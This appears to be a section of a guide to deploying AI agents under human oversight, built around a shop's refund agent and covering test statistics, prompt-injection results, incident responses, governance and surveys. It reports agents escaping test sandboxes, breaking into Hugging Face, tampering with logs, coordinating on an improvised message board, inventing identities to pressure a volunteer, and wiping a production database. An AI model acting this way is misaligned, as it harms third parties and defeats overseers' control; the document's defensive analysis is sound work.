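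The impossible task belongs in the set because agents seem to take some of their worst risks when they are stuck. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their test contained 898 security puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Ordinary office tasks can also become impossible, for example when a password expires or somebody moves a file.

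The shop should test each hazard several times, because a model can act differently on the same ticket from one run to the next. If the agent mishandles a hazard one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and ten runs still have a 35% chance of missing it.

Some test cases should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, auto mode's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are better evidence, because a developer can raise a score on familiar cases by fixing only those cases. Once the shop has used a hidden case to correct a fault, it needs a new hidden case.

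### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent completes *n* runs without a harmful action. If each run has a chance *p* of harm and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The shop used this rule to get its earlier bounds of 1% after 300 clean refunds and 10% after 30 planted errors.

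Under the rule, the shop would need 30,000 clean runs to show that an agent deletes the wrong account less than once in 10,000 runs. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so one harmful refund in 300 runs would leave it at 1.6%. For the most damaging actions, the shop has to rely on access limits and backups, because it will never run enough tests.

Repeated runs of one test case may not be independent, and this made a large difference in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios with injected instructions, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

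| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with the automated reviewer on | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | None of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average for Anthropic's latest models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound for each Claude model is 3/720, or 0.4%. But an agent that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If repeating a scenario ten times adds no information, the sample size is effectively 72, and the bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably between the two. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation *r* between them, *n* runs are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would make the 720 runs equivalent to 131, for a bound of 2.3%.

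The test cannot rule out a success rate of either 0.4% or 4% per attempt. An attacker who can try 100 times has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and a 98% chance at the higher rate.

The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Codex's reviewer had far more to stop, and it stopped most of it. Its 42 failures could have come from as few as five scenarios. If so, the difference between the two products is much less certain than it appears from the percentages.

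Anthropic paid for and published the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. It ran Sol at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. OpenAI then released a new version of its reviewer, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the model in use. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks on August 26 that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in 10 of 15 runs. That sample is too small to give a general success rate, but it shows why a bound applies only to attacks like those tested.

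### Checking that the sandbox holds

A test on dummy systems is safe only if the agent cannot reach real ones. In the summer of 2026, several laboratories discovered that agents had reached real systems during tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes Claude models that broke into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand, and nobody was watching the logs during the tests. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when the news from OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 old runs.

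Six of those runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six, so software has to search all the logs and people have to read what it flags.

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents inside could use an internal service for installing software. They found previously unknown faults in that service and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI normally has a model read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but this monitoring did not run on the evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

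METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the message board, and that agents tried to tamper with logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, so their work cannot establish how well the company handled earlier warnings.

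These models had been told to hack something, and the laboratories had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A refund agent is unlikely to discover a new flaw in its sandbox, but the open connection in Anthropic's tests was a configuration mistake that any company could make.

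The shop can look for such mistakes by trying, from inside the sandbox, to open an outside website and the real order database. Both attempts should fail and set off an alarm. The shop should also list every service the sandbox can use and find out what each one can reach. One check before launch is not enough, because OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

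### Moving to real customers

After the tests with dummy tools, the agent can work on real tickets while the clerk still decides each refund. She decides before she sees the agent's proposal, because people who see a suggestion first tend to follow it. Software then lists the cases where the two differ. Some of the differences will turn out to be the clerk's mistakes, which gives the shop a human error rate to compare with the agent's.

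Suppose the shop gets 200 refund tickets a day. It could widen the agent's role like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limits | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Handle old tickets with dummy tools | No real credentials | 300 different tickets and every planted hazard without a harmful action |
| Proposals | Suggest refunds on real tickets, which the clerk pays | No payment credential | 300 proposals in a row without a harmful error |
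| Small live share | Pay refunds of up to $40 on one ticket in 20 | $400 a day, one customer's records at a time, office hours only | 300 payments without a harmful error, each checked the next morning |
| Wider share | Pay refunds of up to $40 on any ticket | A higher daily cap, with checks on a random sample | A separate decision for larger refunds |

The live share produces ten refunds a day, so 300 take 30 working days. Ten refunds of $40 come to $400, so the daily cap never delays normal work. The cap is also the most that a fault can cost before the next morning's check. Software should choose the tickets at random, because if staff pick the easy ones, 300 clean payments are weak evidence about the rest.

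The shop should decide in advance which events would return the agent to only making proposals, such as a harmful payment, a missed hazard in a repeat test or a gap in the log. A new model, tool or set of instructions should also return it to that stage. Going back is much easier if the clerk still handles enough refunds herself to stay in practice.

Anthropic released auto mode in stages too, leaving it optional at first for large enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it.

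### Watching the agent and stopping it

Nobody can stop an agent they don't know about, so monitoring starts with an inventory. For each agent it should record the owner, the model version, the credentials, the events that can start a run and the way to stop one. The log should then connect every action to one agent and, where there was a gate, to the person who approved it:

```
Time         14:32:07
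Agent        refunds-2, instructions of August 3
Started by   ticket 88123
Action       issue_refund, order 51207, $38.00
Credential   refunds-2 (no other agent uses it)
Approved by  M. Okafor, 14:31:50
Result       paid
```

The log has to be stored where the agent cannot write, and each agent needs its own credential. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for the software service, and removed it from new work during its response in early July.

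The shop needs limits on repeated actions as well as its spending caps, to catch an agent that keeps making things worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-technology company, warns that an agent may take further actions based on its first mistake. The shop's software could stop the agent after three failed payments on one order, or when refunds in an hour reach twice their usual number.

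UK AISI's *Incident Report* shows how fast a prepared team can react. On the morning of July 28, a security alarm flagged unusual data leaving a machine used for hacking tests. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not expected them to act against real people. In the most serious run, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but he or another reviewer refused it.

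The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25, so the alarm may have been up to three days late. It came from general network monitoring, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

An agent with a payment credential could lose the shop $6,000 in an hour by issuing 60 refunds of $100 each. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The shop can be stricter, because a false alarm would only make some customers wait. Its software can revoke the credential immediately, and a person can then decide whether to restart the agent.

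Staff must also cancel queued jobs and switch off the triggers, or a new email may start another run.

Some damage will happen before any alarm, so the company needs a backup that the agent cannot touch. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how a Claude Code agent wiped the systems behind Grigorev's online courses, including two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots disappeared too, as PocketOS's backups had seemed to. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database, and full recovery took about 24 hours. According to BestHub's summary of his post, they found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. He now lets the agent prepare changes for his approval but not carry them out.

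He could not have relied on that snapshot. It is safer to keep copies in a separate account that can only be accessed with a credential no agent holds. Somebody also has to practise restoring them, since a backup may be incomplete or too old.

### One incident from first alarm to restart

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives enough dates to follow a whole response, including a restart that came too early.

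| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alarm flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to a security evaluation but advise that the run can continue |
| July 4 | Heavy use by agents knocks out the internal software service |
| July 5 | Another alarm leads staff to evidence that agents have administrator control of the service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
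| July 7 | Evaluations resume after staff have blocked the known routes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alarm at OpenAI flags unusual use of credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI stops the evaluation, removes accounts that agents created, restricts network access and connects the activity to Hugging Face |
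| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| August 26 | OpenAI reports that some research work is slowly resuming under new controls |

The evaluation did not stop for good until 23 days after the first alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and the alarm on June 27 was probably the best opportunity to stop. Staff had already linked the activity to the agents, and stopping one evaluation would have done little harm compared with what followed.

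The restart on July 7 failed for a different reason. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the people leading the response did not know that agents had been passing messages to one another, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. Before restarting an agent, a company should be able to explain why the agent acted as it did and should ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar. It should also recreate the conditions that led to the fault and check that the new controls hold.

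After July 20, OpenAI was more cautious. It began rebuilding the compromised systems and required each type of work to meet conditions on network access, monitoring and review before it could resume.

Hugging Face also rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alarms so that serious ones now reach a responder within minutes on any day. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to a model running on their own machines and advise others to have one ready before an attack.

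The shop can rehearse its response with a copy of the agent and dummy money. It might have the copy issue 20 refunds in five minutes, then time how long it takes for the alarm to sound, the credential to stop working and the clerk to produce a list of affected customers. It should also delete the dummy order database and measure how long it takes to restore. If that takes a day, the shop needs a way to serve customers without the database for that long.

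## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

A rehearsal can show that the shop is able to stop its agent, but in a real incident somebody has to decide to stop it. An AI governance policy settles in advance who makes that decision, because it sets out who may deploy AI and with what access, checks and accountability. *Policy without control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) cites an IBM study of organisations that had suffered a data breach, in which only 32% had such a policy.

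### What the policy should settle

Every agent needs a named owner who decides whether its benefits justify its risks. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that the owner should be the business leader who approved the agent's use. The head of security should be responsible for the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. He warns that if a company names no owner, business decisions fall to the security team by default.

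A company can also enforce its inventory of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent that is not listed. An agent that an employee builds without telling anyone then cannot log in.

The policy should require a written reason for each autonomy level. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, chose levels for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo the mistake and whether a person could realistically review the request. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

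Writing the reasons down lets other people challenge them. For example, Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but an attacker who gains access through one can copy data before anyone revokes that access.

Before an agent gets wider permissions, its owner should request them and a second person, responsible for security, should approve them. Permissions can also expire. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a new credential before each monthly payroll run. The credential lists the employee records that the payroll agent may use and the most it may transfer.

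Stopping an agent should require less authority than starting it. Anyone who sees it doing harm should be able to switch it off, while restarting it should require the owner's agreement and an explanation of what went wrong. Each deployment also needs a review date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review.

### A record for the refund agent

The shop can put these decisions on one page. In this example, the agent handles 50 of the shop's 200 daily refund tickets, and a clerk approves every payment.

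```
DEPLOYMENT RECORD: refunds-2

Purpose        Answer refund tickets and pay approved refunds
Owner          R. Silva, head of customer service
Version        Vendor's model 4.2, instructions of August 3
Starts when    A logged-in customer opens a refund ticket
Share          1 ticket in 4, chosen at random (about 50 a day)

Autonomy       Read orders       5
               Draft refunds     5
               Pay refunds       4, a clerk approves each one
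               Delete accounts   1, the agent has no credential
Limits         $100 a refund, $2,000 a day
               Email only to the customer on the order

Why accepted   300 old tickets and all planted hazards: no harm
               300 live proposals in a row: no harmful error
               Clerks caught 30 of 30 planted errors
Known gaps     The vendor has published no safety evaluation
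               A customer can lie about damage
               Our tests did not include a persistent attacker
Loss accepted  Up to $2,000 before the next morning's check

Approvers      M. Okafor, L. Costa
               They compare name, order and amount with the ticket
Permissions    R. Silva requests, J. Lind (IT) grants
Stop           Anyone in support or IT, without asking first:
               revoke credential, cancel queue, switch off trigger
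Restart        R. Silva and J. Lind, once they know the cause

Legal check    EU AI Act: not high-risk while it only does refunds
               Customers are told that they are dealing with AI
Review         November 10, or at once after a harmful payment, a gap
               in the log, or a new model, tool, trigger or instruction

Signed         R. Silva, August 10
```

By signing, Silva accepts the risk that remains after the shop has applied its controls, which IMDA calls the residual risk. The page should therefore list the known gaps. If Silva later wants to drop the clerk's approval for small refunds, the record shows that nobody has tested the agent against a persistent attacker.

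### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, and Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use them. The Act also covers non-EU providers that put systems on the EU market. A company planning a high-risk use should check its approval gates and deployment record against both articles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's changes to the Act.

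The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by Annex I, which are part of products under EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |

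Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. Refunding a broken kettle does not resemble any of these, so the shop's agent is probably not high-risk. The same software could be high-risk if the shop used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for judging a person's creditworthiness are high-risk.

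An AI system is not high-risk just because it is an agent. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to check.

A system already on the market or in use before its compliance date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption rewards companies that deploy early. But agents change often, and a company that replaces the model or adds a payment tool will need legal advice on whether the change is significant. Its records should show what changed and when. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

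Some duties already apply to ordinary agents. According to ComplexDiscovery, since August 2, 2026, providers of systems meant to deal directly with people have had to tell them they are dealing with AI. If the shop built its own refund agent, it may count as the provider. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is a weaker requirement than the earlier duty to ensure that understanding. For the shop, that could mean teaching its clerks how the agent tends to fail.

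### Official guidance on agents

Government bodies in several countries have published advice specifically about agents. Singapore's framework has the most detail on assigning responsibility. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

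CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on May 1. NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposed project to adapt existing login standards, such as OAuth.

| Guidance | On privileges | On approval | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
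| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | Each agent has its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Users cannot give it more access than they have | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice the normal length | No |
| Six agencies' guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Minimum access, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed | A person approves actions where a mistake would be costly, and any request to delete logs | No. It is general guidance, not legal advice |
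| NIST's concept paper (Biometric Update) | A company can trace each action to the agent and to the person who delegated the permission | Tracing shows who delegated a permission, which is different from approving each action | No. It proposes a project |

The six agencies ask companies to consider first whether they could simplify or drop a task, and to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But IMDA accepts riskier uses if the controls are strong enough, and gives Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example. Terminal 3's controls sound strict, but IMDA's framework reports no independent test of them.

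The refund agent handles payments and customers' data, so it goes beyond what the six agencies recommend. The shop is free to use it anyway, but its record should explain why. The shop could also partly follow their advice by using ordinary software to refund every order a courier has marked as damaged, which would leave fewer tickets for the agent.

### Who answers for a loss

If the agent sends a $38 refund to the wrong customer named Nguyen, the shop still has to deal with the customer who was owed the money. Blaming the agent or its vendor will not get her paid. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deployed the agent responsible.

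The shop may be able to recover money from the vendor, depending on the contract. IMDA advises settling security, performance and data protection in the contract, and reconsidering the deployment if there are gaps. A useful clause would require the vendor to give notice before changing the model. Without that clause, the shop might find it hard to blame the vendor for an update that made its tests obsolete.

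Within the shop, people should be responsible for what they control. Silva chose the autonomy level and is responsible for the decision to let the agent handle refunds. If the payment service processed a $500 refund because nobody had set the $100 limit, Lind in IT should be responsible for that.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share a job. The six agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after separate agents planned it, retrieved the data and carried it out. Because the work is divided and the logs are scattered, nobody can tell which agent caused the error. If each agent has a different owner, every owner can plausibly deny responsibility. A company should therefore also name one owner for the whole process.

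Financial regulators may expect the responsible person to be senior. According to Nandakumara, the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, the Australian regulator of banks and insurers, both expect a named individual to be accountable for the results of AI. He works for a security vendor and was summarising the rules in an interview, so a financial firm should check the details with its regulator. The shop is not a financial firm, but it could adopt his rule that no agent should be in production without a named owner.

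Naming an executive as the agent's owner helps only if that person can stop the agent, limit its work or pay for more reviewers.

### When a human approver has real control

Putting an employee's name on an approval gate can make a company appear to have human oversight, but it is weak evidence that the oversight works. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. An approver who lacks enough time, the right information or the authority to refuse takes the blame for decisions she could not properly make.

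The shop's clerks spend about 38 minutes a day reviewing 50 refund requests at 45 seconds each. If Silva extended the agent to all 200 tickets without giving the clerks more time, they would have about 11 seconds per request, too little to open the ticket and compare it with the order. The log would look the same as before, with a clerk's name beside every payment.

An approval request can be easy to read and still give the approver inadequate information. IMDA praises CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, for explaining complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the approver sees a first-person promise to back up a database without changing it. If the agent writes that message, the approver is relying on the agent's account of its own action. In Kodathala and colleagues' email test, this kind of account misled all the model approvers.

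A clerk also lacks authority if her manager judges her by the number of tickets she closes, because each refusal makes her look slower.

IMDA treats low override rates and short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping, but a low override rate alone is ambiguous. If one refund request in 50 is wrong and a clerk catches nine in ten of these errors, she will reject only 1.8% of requests while doing her job well. A clerk who approves everything would have a rate of zero, but the two could easily look alike over a single day of 50 requests, so the shop would learn more by planting errors and checking how many the clerk catches.

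Even a clerk with time, information and authority can be responsible only for what she is able to check, so the record limits her task to comparing the name, order and amount. Silva remains responsible for everything else, including the length of the clerk's queue. Software can hold new proposals when more requests are waiting than the clerks have time to read.

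## How many organisations lack AI governance

The most quoted answer comes from IBM's annual study of organisations that have suffered a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM sponsors the study and analyses the results. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 63% of these organisations had no AI governance policy in place. ComplexDiscovery gives the figure for 2026 as 68%. Both totals include organisations that were still writing a policy:

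| AI governance policy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 35% |
| In development | 22% | 33% |
| In place | 37% | 32% |

The headline figure rose because many more organisations were partway through writing a policy, even though fewer had none at all. A report could accurately give the 2026 result as 35% or 68%, depending on whether it counts organisations still writing a policy.

IBM asked about policies to manage AI or to detect "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without their employer's approval. The question covered chatbots as well as agents. The 68% without such policies can therefore include organisations that run no agents, and the 32% with them can include organisations that have strict rules for chatbots but none for their agents.

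### Who IBM studied

IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The study leaves out organisations that had no breach or didn't notice one, as well as very small and very large breaches. Neither the 63% nor the 68% figure is a share of all organisations.

The 602 are not a random sample of breached organisations either. IBM acknowledged in 2025 that its sampling methods "weren't scientific", so margins of error do not apply. It had not tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. It also believed its sample leaned towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes.

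That last bias would make 68% too low as an estimate for all organisations. But breaches may be more common where management is careless, which would make the figure too high. ComplexDiscovery considers an underestimate more likely but advises against treating 68% as a minimum. That advice seems right, because nobody has measured either effect.

Comparisons between years are also weak. IBM recruits different organisations each time, matching them on features such as industry and size, so the figures do not show that any organisation abandoned its policy. The rise from 63% to 68% could be due to chance, since even two random samples of 600 could easily differ by five points. The 11-point rise in unfinished policies is too large to attribute to chance, but it could still come from recruiting different organisations.

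Unlike IBM's data, a larger survey suggests that AI governance is improving. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polls them each year about AI. KBI.Media's *New ISACA Research* (2025) reports that 28% of respondents had a formal AI policy at work in 2025. By 2026 the share was 38%, according to ISACA (2026).

### The 92% without proper access controls

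IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also found that, among organisations that reported an attack on their AI models or applications, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, such as limits on who may use a model. This is the source of the broader claim that 92% of organisations lack such controls. The organisations that reported an attack made up 21% of the 602 in the sample, or about 126. The 92% is therefore about 116 organisations, or 19% of the sample.

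The equivalent figure for 2025 was 97%, from an even smaller group of about 78. IBM (2025) claimed that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached". The 97% figure alone cannot establish this, because it does not show how many organisations without an AI breach lacked the same controls.

In the 2026 results, 40% of organisations across the whole sample used access controls on their AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI breach had such controls, compared with 8% of those with one. But the 8% refers to "proper" controls, and an organisation that has just had its AI breached has an obvious reason to decide that its controls were not proper.

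People often repeat these percentages without the correct denominator. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, applies the 68% to organisations that had an AI-related incident, although the figure describes the whole sample. *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), by Kiteworks, which sells software that controls what AI systems can access, recommends treating the 92% as a "sector-wide benchmark".

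IBM's *What data leaders need to know* also misreports a figure, stating that only 37% of breached organisations had approval processes or oversight mechanisms for AI. In the 2025 report, 37% is the share with a policy. Only 45% of those with a policy had strict approval processes for deploying AI, or about 17% of the sample.

The 2025 report also states that 87% of organisations had no policies or processes to reduce AI risk. The chart beside that statement shows 32% regularly auditing their models, which is one such process, so the 87% and the 32% cannot describe the same group. IBM also does not explain how the 87% fits with its much lower figure of 63% for missing governance.

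### Seven other surveys

Several surveys by companies and associations deal more directly with agents, or with whether controls work. The consulting firm Deloitte covers agents in its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Help Net Security describes a survey from Illumio, and *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from the consultancy Avanade. IT-Online reports results from the research firm Gartner, and Market Business News covers a separate IBM survey carried out by the polling firm Censuswide. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives.

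| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | 3,235 senior leaders involved in their companies' AI work, in 24 countries | A mature model for governing autonomous agents | 21% |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and similar jobs | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| | | A limited policy | 30% |
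| | | No active policy | 25% |
| Illumio, 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| | | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| | | Ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Gartner, June–July 2026 | 298 leaders of IT infrastructure teams in the US and UK | Automatic circuit breakers for runaway agents | 15% |
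| | | Governance that they call weak | 57% |
| IBM with Censuswide, September 2026 | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Governance designed to scale with the use of agents | 37% |
| Avanade, published November 2026 | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | A need for a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% |
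| EY, published September 2026 | Senior AI executives | Whether controls keep up with deployment | They do not, with no percentage in EY's summary |

Some of these figures measure something other than a lack of governance. Avanade's 87% is the clearest case, because a manager with good controls could still want better ones. Illumio's 62% includes companies that added safeguards a month after launch as well as those that never added them. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks the second group is larger, since companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better and "that day rarely comes". The 62% is not evidence for or against his opinion.

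The 37% in IBM's survey with Censuswide is also unrelated to the 37% of breached organisations that had a policy in 2025, because the two groups answered different questions a year apart.

### How the same problem can be 25% or 79%

Suppose the shop has its one-page record for the refund agent and has rehearsed stopping it, but is still drafting an AI policy for the rest of the business. The shop could count as lacking AI governance in one survey but not in another.

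| Share without it | What they lack | Would the shop be among them? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (ISACA) | Any active AI policy | Perhaps. It depends on whether the shop counts the agent's record as a limited policy |
| 35% (IBM, 2026) | An AI governance policy, even in draft | No |
| 68% (IBM, 2026) | A finished AI governance policy | Yes |
| 79% (Deloitte) | A mature model for governing agents | It depends on what the person answering thinks "mature" means |
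| 88% (ISACA) | A documented shutdown process that the organisation tests regularly | No, if it repeats the rehearsal |

All five figures can be accurate, because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. IBM's figures describe organisations that had been breached, and Deloitte's describe companies it chose because they were "on the leading edge of AI". ISACA's percentages are shares of people, so a bank with 20 members in the poll counts 20 times. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 25% and 35%, so the figures should not be compared as if they were points on a single scale.

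The word "mature" makes the 79% especially hard to interpret. In a later article, Deloitte gives examples of mature governance, including clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a full record of their actions. Two executives with identical controls could disagree about whether theirs were mature. In the same survey, 30% of leaders rated their organisation highly prepared for AI in risk and governance, while 21% claimed a mature governance model for agents.

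### Planned agents and agents in use

Deloitte's 21% often appears beside another of its figures, 74%, which is the share of leaders who expected their companies to use agents at least moderately within two years. Only 23% of companies used them that much at the time of the survey, so the two figures don't show that most companies run agents and few govern them.

Slack-Jorgensen (2026), in *As the Use Agentic AI Increases, Governance Frameworks Stagnate*, correctly reports separately that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years and that 23% already use them at least moderately. Deloitte's own summary also describes the 74% as companies that plan to deploy agents. This wording can mislead readers into thinking that most companies had not yet started, but another 52% already used agents minimally, so three-quarters were using them to some extent.

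The other quarter used no agents, so they did not need a mature model for governing them. The 79% is therefore not the share of companies that run agents without governance. Deloitte reports use and governance separately, so the share of all companies that used agents at least moderately without a mature model could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. It would be 2% if every company with a mature model were among the 23% that used agents at least moderately, and 23% if none were.

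The survey is also more than a year old, and many of these companies have probably expanded their use of agents since then. Some will have improved their governance too.

### Having a policy and enforcing it

In IBM's 2025 study, only 34% of the organisations with an AI governance policy regularly audited for unapproved AI, and only 22% tested their AI by attacking it. That is about 13% and 8% of all the organisations in the study.

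The 2026 figures for the same controls are harder to interpret. ComplexDiscovery and Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) both report that strict approval for AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%. Neither mentions that the 45% was a share of only the organisations with a policy. If the 38% was too, about 12% of the whole 2026 sample had strict approval.

In the 2026 result most relevant to agents, ComplexDiscovery reports that 46% of breached organisations secured the credentials of machines and agents in their AI workflows. Respondents could have counted different measures, from a password vault to regular reviews, so the figure does not show how many organisations apply least privilege to their agents.

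ISACA's members report a similar gap between writing rules and being ready to act on them. While 38% have a formal policy, only 12% have a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, according to ISACA (2026). More than half (56%) do not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident. Some of them may be auditors or privacy officers whose colleagues do know, but the person who notices an agent doing harm may be just as poorly informed. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that what matters is whether staff can use a control under time pressure, which the shop's rehearsals test.

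People also claim less when the question is more specific. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed the first but not the second. An investigator trying to find out who received a wrong refund would need to audit the agent's actions.

In Gartner's survey, 57% of respondents called their governance weak, yet 70% believed their agents were operating within safe boundaries, so at least 27% held both views. They could be right if their agents do only harmless work, but 95% of the organisations surveyed had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year.

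It is also unclear how much a policy helps. IBM's 2025 report associates AI governance policies with breaches that cost about $147,000 less, roughly 3% of the average breach cost. IBM looked at each factor separately, so the saving could come from other things that well-run organisations do. Breach cost is also a poor measure of the risk that an agent will delete records or pay the wrong person.

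### Pressure to deploy

The surveys give some idea of why controls arrive late. In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both, a figure unrelated to Deloitte's 79%.

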